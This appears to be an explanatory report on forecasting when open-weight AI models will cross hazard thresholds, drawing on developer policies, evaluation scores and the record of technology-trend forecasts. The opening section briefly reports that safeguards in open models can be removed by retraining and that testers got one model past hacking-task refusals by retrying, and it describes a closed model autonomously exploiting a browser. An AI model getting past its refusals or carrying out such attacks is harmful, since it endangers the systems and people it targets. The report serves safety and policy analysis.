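# How much warning trend extrapolation gives before open models cross hazard thresholds

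## What does it mean for an open model to cross a hazard threshold?

An open-weight model, or open model, is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models from 2026, are open. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through an interface it controls, as the American company OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

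The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable model in the institute's tests has consistently been closed. This gives defenders some notice, since an open model may later do what only a closed model can do now. Forecasters hope to get longer notice by using past trends in ability to predict when an open model will become dangerous. The length of that notice depends on what counts as dangerous and on which dates mark the start and end of the notice period.

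### Why a developer cannot take an open model back

Open release has benefits. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it staying the same. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires.

A developer that releases an open model gives up control over how people use it. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, screen requests with classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous content), ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model, because every request passes through its servers. OpenAI relied heavily on this control with Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limiting advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first, applying stricter refusals to accounts the company judged risky, and running monitors that can stop a task midway.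 A developer can't apply any of these measures to a copy of an open model on a stranger's computer.

A downloaded copy of a model keeps its refusal training, so it declines the harmful requests its developer trained it to decline, at least at first. But anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) cites thousands of versions of advanced open models on the sharing platform Hugging Face from which users have removed the safeguards. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released after extra safety testing. Often, retraining isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

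A developer who discovers a problem after release can publish a safer version, but the old one stays on the disks of everyone who downloaded it.

### Where developers draw the line

A hazard threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government calls for stronger safeguards. Özcan and colleagues say that no shared standard tells developers when an open release is acceptable. The closest thing to a definition is in the policies that large closed-model companies write for themselves.

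OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two corresponding thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for hacking.

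| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | The model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with catastrophic potential |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: an expert could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or the model, given laboratory equipment, could produce a regulated or new biological agent with no human involved | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and carry a new weapon from design to use |
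| Hacking | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
| Advanced hacking | Critical: the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them unaided; or it plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |

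Closed models have already crossed several of these thresholds. OpenAI treated a model as High in hacking for the first time in February 2026, and seven months later Astra became its first model at Critical. OpenAI also treats Astra as High, but not Critical, in biology.

Developers also change the wording of their thresholds, which matters to anyone forecasting a crossing. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. In March 2025 it added a weapons threshold covering help to moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it again revised its threshold for new weapons, which now concerns teams with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 wording when it released Astra, but it had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further.

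Neither company's policy binds other developers, and the safeguards in both policies assume a closed model. Anthropic, for instance, wants developers to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, which is pointless once the developer has published them. The thresholds can still be used to judge how dangerous an open model is, but most of the prescribed safeguards don't apply to it.

### How a test score comes to stand for a harm

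All these definitions concern what people could do in the real world with a model's help. Nobody can check that directly by giving novices a model and seeing whether they build a weapon, so developers choose tests that they think track the ability and treat a certain score on each as a warning line.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, sets out the steps for biology. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices fail mainly because they lack practical laboratory skills, especially the unwritten know-how needed to get experiments to succeed. It then asks the model questions about failed experiments and compares the model's score with a human expert score, which it calls an "indicative threshold". Because Astra is trained to refuse some of these questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

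| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Faults in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten know-how, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

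Astra passes two of the four lines on its plain scores and three if refusals count as correct. The count of three is the relevant one for an open model because users can remove the refusals. OpenAI concluded from these results that it should, as a precaution, treat Astra as High, but said that laboratory studies comparing people with and without the model's help might change that conclusion.

Where to draw the lines is a choice. Three of them mark roughly the 80th percentile of small groups of experts: 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the last. The virologists averaged 22.1%. If OpenAI had drawn the line there instead of at 31%, a model could have crossed it sooner without enabling a novice to do anything more. The choice is even harder for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on where to put three of its four current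 lines, and calls all four preliminary.

No single score determined whether Astra was Critical for hacking. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in its training data. An experiment gave stronger evidence. OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser without guidance, and it broke into a version lacking some of the usual protections after 29 hours, then into the official release after 12 more. However, the outside testing company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. OpenAI weighed these results and judged the model Critical, though someone else could have looked at the same evidence and waited.

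Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A forecaster needs a specific score to extrapolate to, so they have to guess what a model will score when it is judged to have passed. A wrong guess shifts the forecast date even if the forecast of scores is perfect.

### Extending a trend to a threshold

Many measures of technology grow roughly exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period. This growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis is an equal multiplication. A forecaster fits a line to past results and extends it to find the date when it reaches the threshold. If a measure is now *y* and doubles every *d* months, it will reach a threshold *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*y*) months.

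Suppose the best open model today can complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert two hours. This task length, at a stated success rate, is the model's time horizon. Suppose also that the time horizon has been doubling every six months, and that a forecaster believes a model becomes dangerous at 16 hours. Going from two hours to 16 takes three doublings, so the trend reaches the threshold in 18 months. This forecast is right only if the doubling continues at the same pace and 16 hours is the dangerous level. Percentage scores suit this method less well because they stop at 100, as Astra's did on ExploitBench, and a model can keep improving after its score reaches that limit.

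### Four dates and the warning between them

The same invented case can show what "warning" means. The forecaster makes the forecast in month 0. A closed model crosses the threshold in month 10. An open model crosses it in month 16, two months earlier than the forecaster expected. Evaluators establish in month 19 that the open model has crossed.

The crossing date is the day a model at or above the threshold becomes available. For an open model, that is the day its developer publishes the weights. Forecast warning is the time between a forecast firm enough to act on and the crossing it predicts. In this example, the forecaster predicted a crossing in 18 months, and it happened after 16. Open-model lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open model matching it, which is six months here. AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months for recent models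 and describes it as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed systems.

Detection delay is the time between a model's release and a trustworthy finding that it has crossed the threshold, which is three months in the example. It can be zero or negative if the developer tests its own model thoroughly before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it confirmed the finding on 1 September, two days before releasing the model. Developers of open models can also test before release. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, training a version to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. But Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Outsiders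 may have to wait for the weights. AISI, for example, planned to test Kimi K3, another open model, once its developer had published them.

Usable lead time is the warning time left for action after delays in detection and decision. Suppose a government in the example needs four months to decide on a measure. If it acts on the forecast, it has 12 of the 16 months left. If it waits for a closed model to cross, the open-model lag gives it six months. Confirming that the closed model has crossed takes one month and the decision takes four, which leaves one. If it waits for evaluators to confirm that the open model has crossed, its decision comes in month 23, seven months after the weights went public. Only the forecast leaves enough time for slow measures, such as replacing vulnerable software across a health service. To use that time, the government has to commit itself in month 0, before it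 can know how far off the forecast will be.

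## How accurate have forecasts of technology trends been?

A government deciding whether to act on a forecast can look up how wrong similar forecasts have been. Cost forecasts have the best record to check, because many products have price histories going back decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used such histories to make thousands of hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only older data and then checked against later data. They also derived a formula for how large an error to expect, which forecasters can apply to new trends.

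### Costs as a random walk

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers later found that the costs of many unrelated products also change by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually much more slowly. Farmer and Lafond call this pattern Moore's law.

No cost falls by exactly the same percentage every year, so a forecaster has to decide what the deviations mean. The usual straight-line fit treats each deviation as temporary. If solar panels are unusually expensive this year, the forecaster expects next year's price to be back on the line. Farmer and Lafond instead treat the log of cost as a random walk with drift:

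*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *μ* + *n*

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost and *μ* is the drift, the average change in *y* per year. The shock *n* is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*, the volatility. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so shocks persist and accumulate. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, this model forecast better on average than the fitted line, especially over short periods.

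Solar panel prices fell by about 10% in an average year (a drift of −0.10), but shocks of 15% in either direction were normal (a volatility of 0.15). The price should therefore rise in about one year in four, even though the long-run trend is steeply downward.

### How the error grows

To forecast the log cost *τ* years ahead, the forecaster adds *τ* times the estimated drift to the latest log cost. The estimated drift is the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel out, so this average equals the latest log cost minus the log cost *m* years earlier, all divided by *m*.

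This forecast can go wrong in two ways. One is that new shocks arrive. Each future year brings a shock with variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so *τ* years contribute *τK*². The other is that the estimated drift is wrong. It is an average of *m* changes, each of which contains a shock of variance *K*², so its own variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecaster multiplies the drift by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*² and makes it *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two contributions add up:

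expected squared error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* in the brackets would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly. The *τ*²/*m* shrinks with a longer history but grows with the square of the horizon. The two are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the data reach back, and beyond that point most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate. With a volatility of 0.15 and five past changes, the formula gives these errors:

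| Years ahead | New shocks (*τ*) | Wrong drift (*τ*²/*m*) | Sum | Typical error in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | factor of 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | factor of 4.5 |

Measuring more often doesn't reduce the error in the estimated drift. Two years of monthly data contain 24 changes instead of two, but their average still depends only on the first and last values. Monthly data do help to estimate the volatility. Estimating the drift more accurately requires a longer history, which young fields such as AI lack.

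The formula so far treats *K* as known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same few changes. If those years happened to be calm, the estimate is too low and the forecast looks more certain than it is. Farmer and Lafond therefore multiply the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This doubles it when *m* is 5 and adds only 15% when *m* is 16. With three changes or fewer, the expected squared error is not finite. The errors also follow Student's *t* distribution instead of a normal one, so very large errors are more common.

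Their second correction is for autocorrelation, the tendency of each year's progress to resemble the previous year's. This arises partly because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes look alike. In the extended model, each year's shock is a new part plus a fraction *θ* of the previous year's new part. When *θ* is positive, shocks reinforce each other more often than they cancel out. For long horizons and long histories, this multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²). Farmer and Lafond chose a *θ* of 0.63, which gives a multiplier of 1.9 and makes the typical error almost 40% larger.

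The full method was also applied to solar panel prices, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013. If the trend continues, the price in 2030 will be about 18% of its 2013 level. The formula gives roughly a two-in-three chance that it will be between 7% and 51% of that level, and a 5% chance that it will not have fallen at all.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, taking whatever data they could find. They kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. About three-quarters of these are chemicals and metals, and the rest include transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and wind turbines. Many of the histories cover only 10 to 20 years, so Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from five changes (*m* = 5) to leave more years for testing. They then made hindcasts from every possible starting year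 to every possible later year, for a total of 8,212, of which 6,391 covered 20 years or less.

Forecast errors for transistor and polystyrene prices aren't directly comparable because one price is far more volatile than the other. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth in error that the formula gives for that forecast horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow one distribution, regardless of the technology or horizon.

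The real forecast errors closely matched the distribution the model predicted. Farmer and Lafond tested the match by simulating 10,000 artificial data sets in which the model was true by construction. Between 16% and 21% of these, depending on how distance is measured, lay further from the predicted distribution than the real data did, so the real errors are about what the model would produce by chance. When the model left out autocorrelation, the fit was much worse, and the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

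However, Farmer and Lafond chose *θ* = 0.63 because it matched the observed errors. The average across individual technologies was only 0.25, and with that value, about 1% or fewer of the simulated data sets deviated as much as the real one. The test therefore provides little evidence about the overall size of the errors, which adjusting *θ* helped to match. It provides stronger evidence about how errors grow with the forecast horizon, since a single value of *θ* had to fit 20 horizons at once.

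The number of hindcasts also overstates the amount of evidence. Hindcasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, and a long data series allows many more hindcasts than a short one. By the paper's counting rule, one 79-year series on American milk accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much.

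For horizons of up to 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency to forecast too much or too little progress. Beyond 11 years, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. Longer histories gave better forecasts, as expected if a technology's drift stays roughly constant. When they raised the length of the history, *m*, from 4 to 16, errors shrank about as much as the model predicted. Trends for some of the 53 technologies changed abruptly, and the measured errors include the effect of those changes.

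Dropping the 13 other technologies is harder to defend. Hindcasts are supposed to use only what was known at the time of the forecast, but Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have done. The discarded group includes crude oil, petrol, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in the data. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test on random halves of their sample, but they drew these from the 53 technologies they had kept, so the check can't show how the selection affected the results. AI ability has improved so clearly that it would pass their test easily. But a forecaster wants to know whether it will keep improving, and errors measured only on technologies that did improve are probably too small for a trend that might stall.

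The data are also yearly costs, whereas hazard thresholds concern what a model can do. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product in 1970 and 2010, but television sets changed, and Farmer and Lafond expect such changes to make the data noisier and the forecasts worse. An AI score has the further weakness that it is measured on a test somebody designed. The formula can reasonably be applied to the time horizon, which has no ceiling, but the volatility used in it has to be estimated from AI results.

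### Faster progress is less steady

One might expect a rapidly improving technology to be easier to forecast, because its trend stands out from the noise. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises along with the rate of improvement. The straight line that best fits their 53 technologies is

*K* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

where the improvement rate is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of the cost. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies (*R*² = 0.87).

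| Technology | Improvement rate | Measured volatility | Volatility on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Polystyrene | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Milk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

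Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this. They suggest that technology investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, as investors in shares do, or that rapid improvement amplifies any fluctuations.

The five fastest technologies in the table largely determine the line, because no other improved at a rate above 0.12. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the logarithms of both quantities, which gives these five less influence. In that fit, volatility is about 0.51 × (improvement rate)^0.72, and *R*² falls to 0.73.

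The choice between the straight line and the curve makes a large difference for AI. A time horizon that doubles every six months grows at a rate of 1.39 a year, which is faster than any of the 53 costs fell. At that rate, the straight line gives a volatility of about 1.07 and the curve about 0.64, so a typical yearly shock would move the time horizon up or down by a factor of roughly two to three. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, and from costs to abilities, so the volatility of AI trends still needs to be measured directly.

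### Does production predict better than time?

A trend over time doesn't explain why costs fall. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that they fall because manufacturers learn by making things. He had studied aircraft manufacture, where costs fell by a constant percentage each time the total number of aircraft built doubled. If he was right, forecasters should do better by tracking cumulative production than by counting years.

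Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 technologies, nearly all from the same collection. They related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log cumulative production, and made hindcasts as before. Although they supplied Wright's method with the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has, it did only slightly better than extrapolating costs from time alone. The difference was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few hindcasts to judge by.

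The two methods give similar forecasts because cumulative production tends to grow steadily. If cost falls by *ω* for each unit of growth in log cumulative production, and cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, then cost falls by *ωr* every year, which is a calendar trend. Yearly production fluctuates, but adding it up smooths out the fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows by 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as that of yearly production. For solar panels, the two methods gave yearly price declines of 0.1209 and 0.1213.

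The methods give different forecasts when production stops growing steadily. If Wright was right that producing more causes prices to fall, a government that doubles its orders for solar panels can expect a faster fall in price, which a calendar trend would not predict. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the cause. They also warn of a strong sample bias, because their data come from published examples of the pattern they were testing.

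Forecasters who predict costs from production must also forecast production. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to rockets and projects that the cost of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 to $300 in 2040. The projection assumes that the mass sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, so the study also includes scenarios with slower and faster growth. Forecasts also depend on the details of the learning model. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports that several defensible learning models for equipment that makes hydrogen from water produce materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate. Farmer and Lafond's formula leaves out this uncertainty because forecasters choose a model before applying the formula.

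For AI, the natural counterparts of production are inputs such as computing power and research spending. Lafond and colleagues' result suggests that forecasters lose little accuracy by extrapolating AI trends over time, as long as these inputs keep growing at their usual pace. If that growth speeds up or slows down, an extrapolation based only on time won't account for the change.

### Trends that level off

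Costs can keep falling by a constant percentage for decades, but some quantities have a ceiling. The share of households with a refrigerator, for example, can't exceed 100%. Such quantities often follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near the ceiling. A forecaster who suspects a ceiling has to estimate where it is, usually while the quantity is still rising.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows that standard methods of fitting these curves underestimate the ceiling on average. The bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. A forecaster who expects a trend to flatten may therefore predict too early an end to rapid growth, which for a dangerous ability would be a worse mistake than predicting too late an end.

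Wagenvoort also compiled 120 histories of technology adoption and used what they had in common to build forecasts whose 90% ranges contained the outcome about 90% of the time. Ranges this reliable can still be too wide for a planner to decide, for example, how much energy storage to build. His median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, but the 90% range runs from 13 to 470. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower range of 18 to 290, but the top is still 16 times the bottom.

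### How experts compare with trend lines

Many technology forecasts rely on expert judgement. In principle, experts can consider things that are not yet in the data, such as a promising new laboratory result. But Farmer and Lafond point out that experts may also share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the outcome. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

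In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They did the same for forecasts they produced with four statistical models, using only data from before each forecast date. Two of the ideas behind the models are that cost falls with time and that it falls with cumulative production. The longest forecasts were for ten years ahead.

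Model-based forecasts of technology costs were more accurate than expert forecasts, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, one of the institutes involved. The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their 5th to 95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain it. The experts were overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 are again generally narrower than the models'.

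Yet both groups' median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, because costs fell faster than either past data or experts had suggested. Meng and colleagues think policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector at once. Six related technologies in one decade provide few independent tests, and the researchers decline to conclude that models beat experts in general. For someone relying on a warning, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. Progress was faster than forecast here, but slightly slower than forecast in Farmer and Lafond's longest hindcasts.

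Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics instead of how quickly its costs will fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert and colleagues tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual ones by 83% to 100%.

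### Whether it will happen, and when

Cost forecasts are convenient to assess because we can measure how close they came. Many other forecasts predict events, such as the arrival of a new weapon or an open model crossing a hazard threshold, and a judge has to decide whether each one came true.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. The forecasts about computing and communications did much better, with about 80% correct. Albright attributes this to the trends towards cheaper and more powerful electronics, which were already visible in 1967 and which forecasters could therefore extrapolate.

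Military forecasts appear to have been more accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, extracted 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of these forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts were at least half right. Forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Forecasts about cyber and electronic warfare scored 0.94.

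The scoring behind that last figure was generous, which makes it less encouraging for forecasting hacking ability than it looks. A forecast counted as entirely true if the technology was on sale, in use or through its final tests anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had arrived 15 years early. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, and left out statements too vague to judge. The list includes some contradictory pairs, such as forecasts that aircraft would and would not have electromagnetic guns by 2020, so one of each pair had to be right. Kott and Perconti excluded forecasts about biological weapons.

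Forecasts score much lower when the date has to be right as well. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted ten years ahead therefore had to happen between seven and 13 years after the forecast. Kott and Perconti report that about 38% or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, and 14% of longer ones. The invented forecaster who predicted a crossing in 18 months and saw it after 16 would have passed, since the window runs from about 13 months to 23.

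Fye and colleagues examined nine features of the forecasts, and only the method and the length of the forecast period made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. These findings fit the results on energy costs and suggest using experts to identify dangerous abilities and measured trends to predict when they will arrive. Forecast dates were about as likely to be too early as too late, so a government can't correct them by always adding or subtracting a year.

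These hit rates cover only forecasts that somebody made. Kott and Perconti did not count the military technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of their five sources had predicted, though they call such omissions just as serious as false predictions. A forecast that gets a crossing date wrong by two years may still give a government some time to prepare, but forecasts give no warning of an ability that nobody thought to track.

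## How often do technology trends break?

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that a technology keeps roughly the same average rate of progress, with random shocks around it. This assumption fails for some technologies. A trend break is either a lasting change in the rate of progress or a single jump far off the trend, and the two types cause different forecast errors.

### Jumps, changes of slope and reversals

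A jump is one result far ahead of the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate from the higher level. In a change of slope, progress speeds up or slows down and continues at the new rate. In a reversal, the measure starts to move in the opposite direction.

Suppose a machine's performance is 100 units today and has been doubling every two years. Reaching a threshold of 1,600 units takes four doublings, so a forecaster predicts that the machine will cross it in year 8. The table shows what happens if the trend breaks just after the forecast.

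| Year | Forecast | Jump to four times the trend | Slope steepens to a doubling every year | Reversal to a halving every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 400 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 6 | 800 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 | 6.25 |

The jump and the steeper slope both bring the crossing forward to year 4, which halves the warning time. After the jump, the forecast stays too low by a factor of four, while with the steeper slope the error grows from a factor of four in year 4 to a factor of 16 in year 8.

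The two breaks also differ in how easily the forecaster can recover. Suppose the forecaster extrapolates again in year 2, from the latest value and at the old rate. After the jump, the new forecast correctly puts the crossing in year 4. After the change of slope, it puts the crossing in year 6, still two years late. After the reversal, the crossing never comes, so any preparations were unnecessary.

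### Searching history for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group interested in whether AI might progress suddenly, looked for jumps in other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, ships, explosives and particle accelerators.

AI Impacts looked for jumps rather than choosing trends at random. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then looked for data on measures that each development might have affected.

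The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new result of 800 represents 100 years of progress. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

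In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years' progress, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. One event can cause jumps in several trends, and ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. They include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram.

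Large, robust jumps were rare, occurring at an average rate of about 0.1% per year per trend. But they made up an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, which is the more useful figure for someone watching a threshold. A threshold placed at random along the trend would have about a one-in-seven chance of falling inside such a jump.

When jumps are measured in years of progress, a jump in a fast trend must be much larger to count. A measure that doubles every two years must jump by a factor of 32 to gain ten years, and one that doubles every six months must jump by a factor of about a million. The jump in the invented example gained only four years, so AI Impacts would not have counted it, although it halved the forecaster's warning.

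### Where jumps occur

Jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had only two jumps between them, neither large. Irregular trends were also more prone to jumps. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had at least one jump, compared with about half of the 20 that kept a consistent shape.

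Four of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps involved the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In Grace's account, steady progress in aeroplanes led to a jump with the first non-stop flight in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace argues that someone following both rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted it. A forecaster who extrapolates only from past Atlantic crossings gets no warning of a rival technology that cannot yet make the crossing.

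A jump may also mean that the rate of progress has changed. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance jumped from roughly 30 to over 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump, and it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who extrapolates from the new level at the old rate will often underestimate progress again.

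### How far selection inflates the numbers

AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because it picked trends that seemed likely to have jumps. Other biases could make the figures too low, since the researchers examined several trends only over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them. They also counted only progress that was faster than expected, so the figures don't cover slowdowns or reversals.

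The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't, and rated 12 of the jumps as big. If we guess that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust, the rate is four in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

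This sample is fairer, but the judgements are rougher because Sempere mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry. Sempere also admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Together, the two studies suggest that between a tenth and a third of technologies have had a large, robust jump at some point.

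### DNA sequencing: a fall that came early

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has published the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome since 2001. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which summarises NHGRI's figures, puts it at about $95 million in 2001 and about $3 million in January 2008, which means it halved about every 15 months.

A forecaster extending that trend from January 2008 would have expected the cost to reach $750,000 in mid-2010 and $1,500 at the end of 2021. It reached $750,000 later in 2008 and fell just below $1,500 by late 2015, six years earlier than forecast. A forecast made a few months before January 2008 would have been even further off, because the January figure already includes some of the unusual fall.

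The break occurred because sequencing centres replaced Sanger sequencing, the standard technique until then, with machines that read millions of short DNA fragments in parallel. Such machines had been on sale since 2005, so someone following the equipment could have seen that a break was possible before it appeared in the institute's costs.

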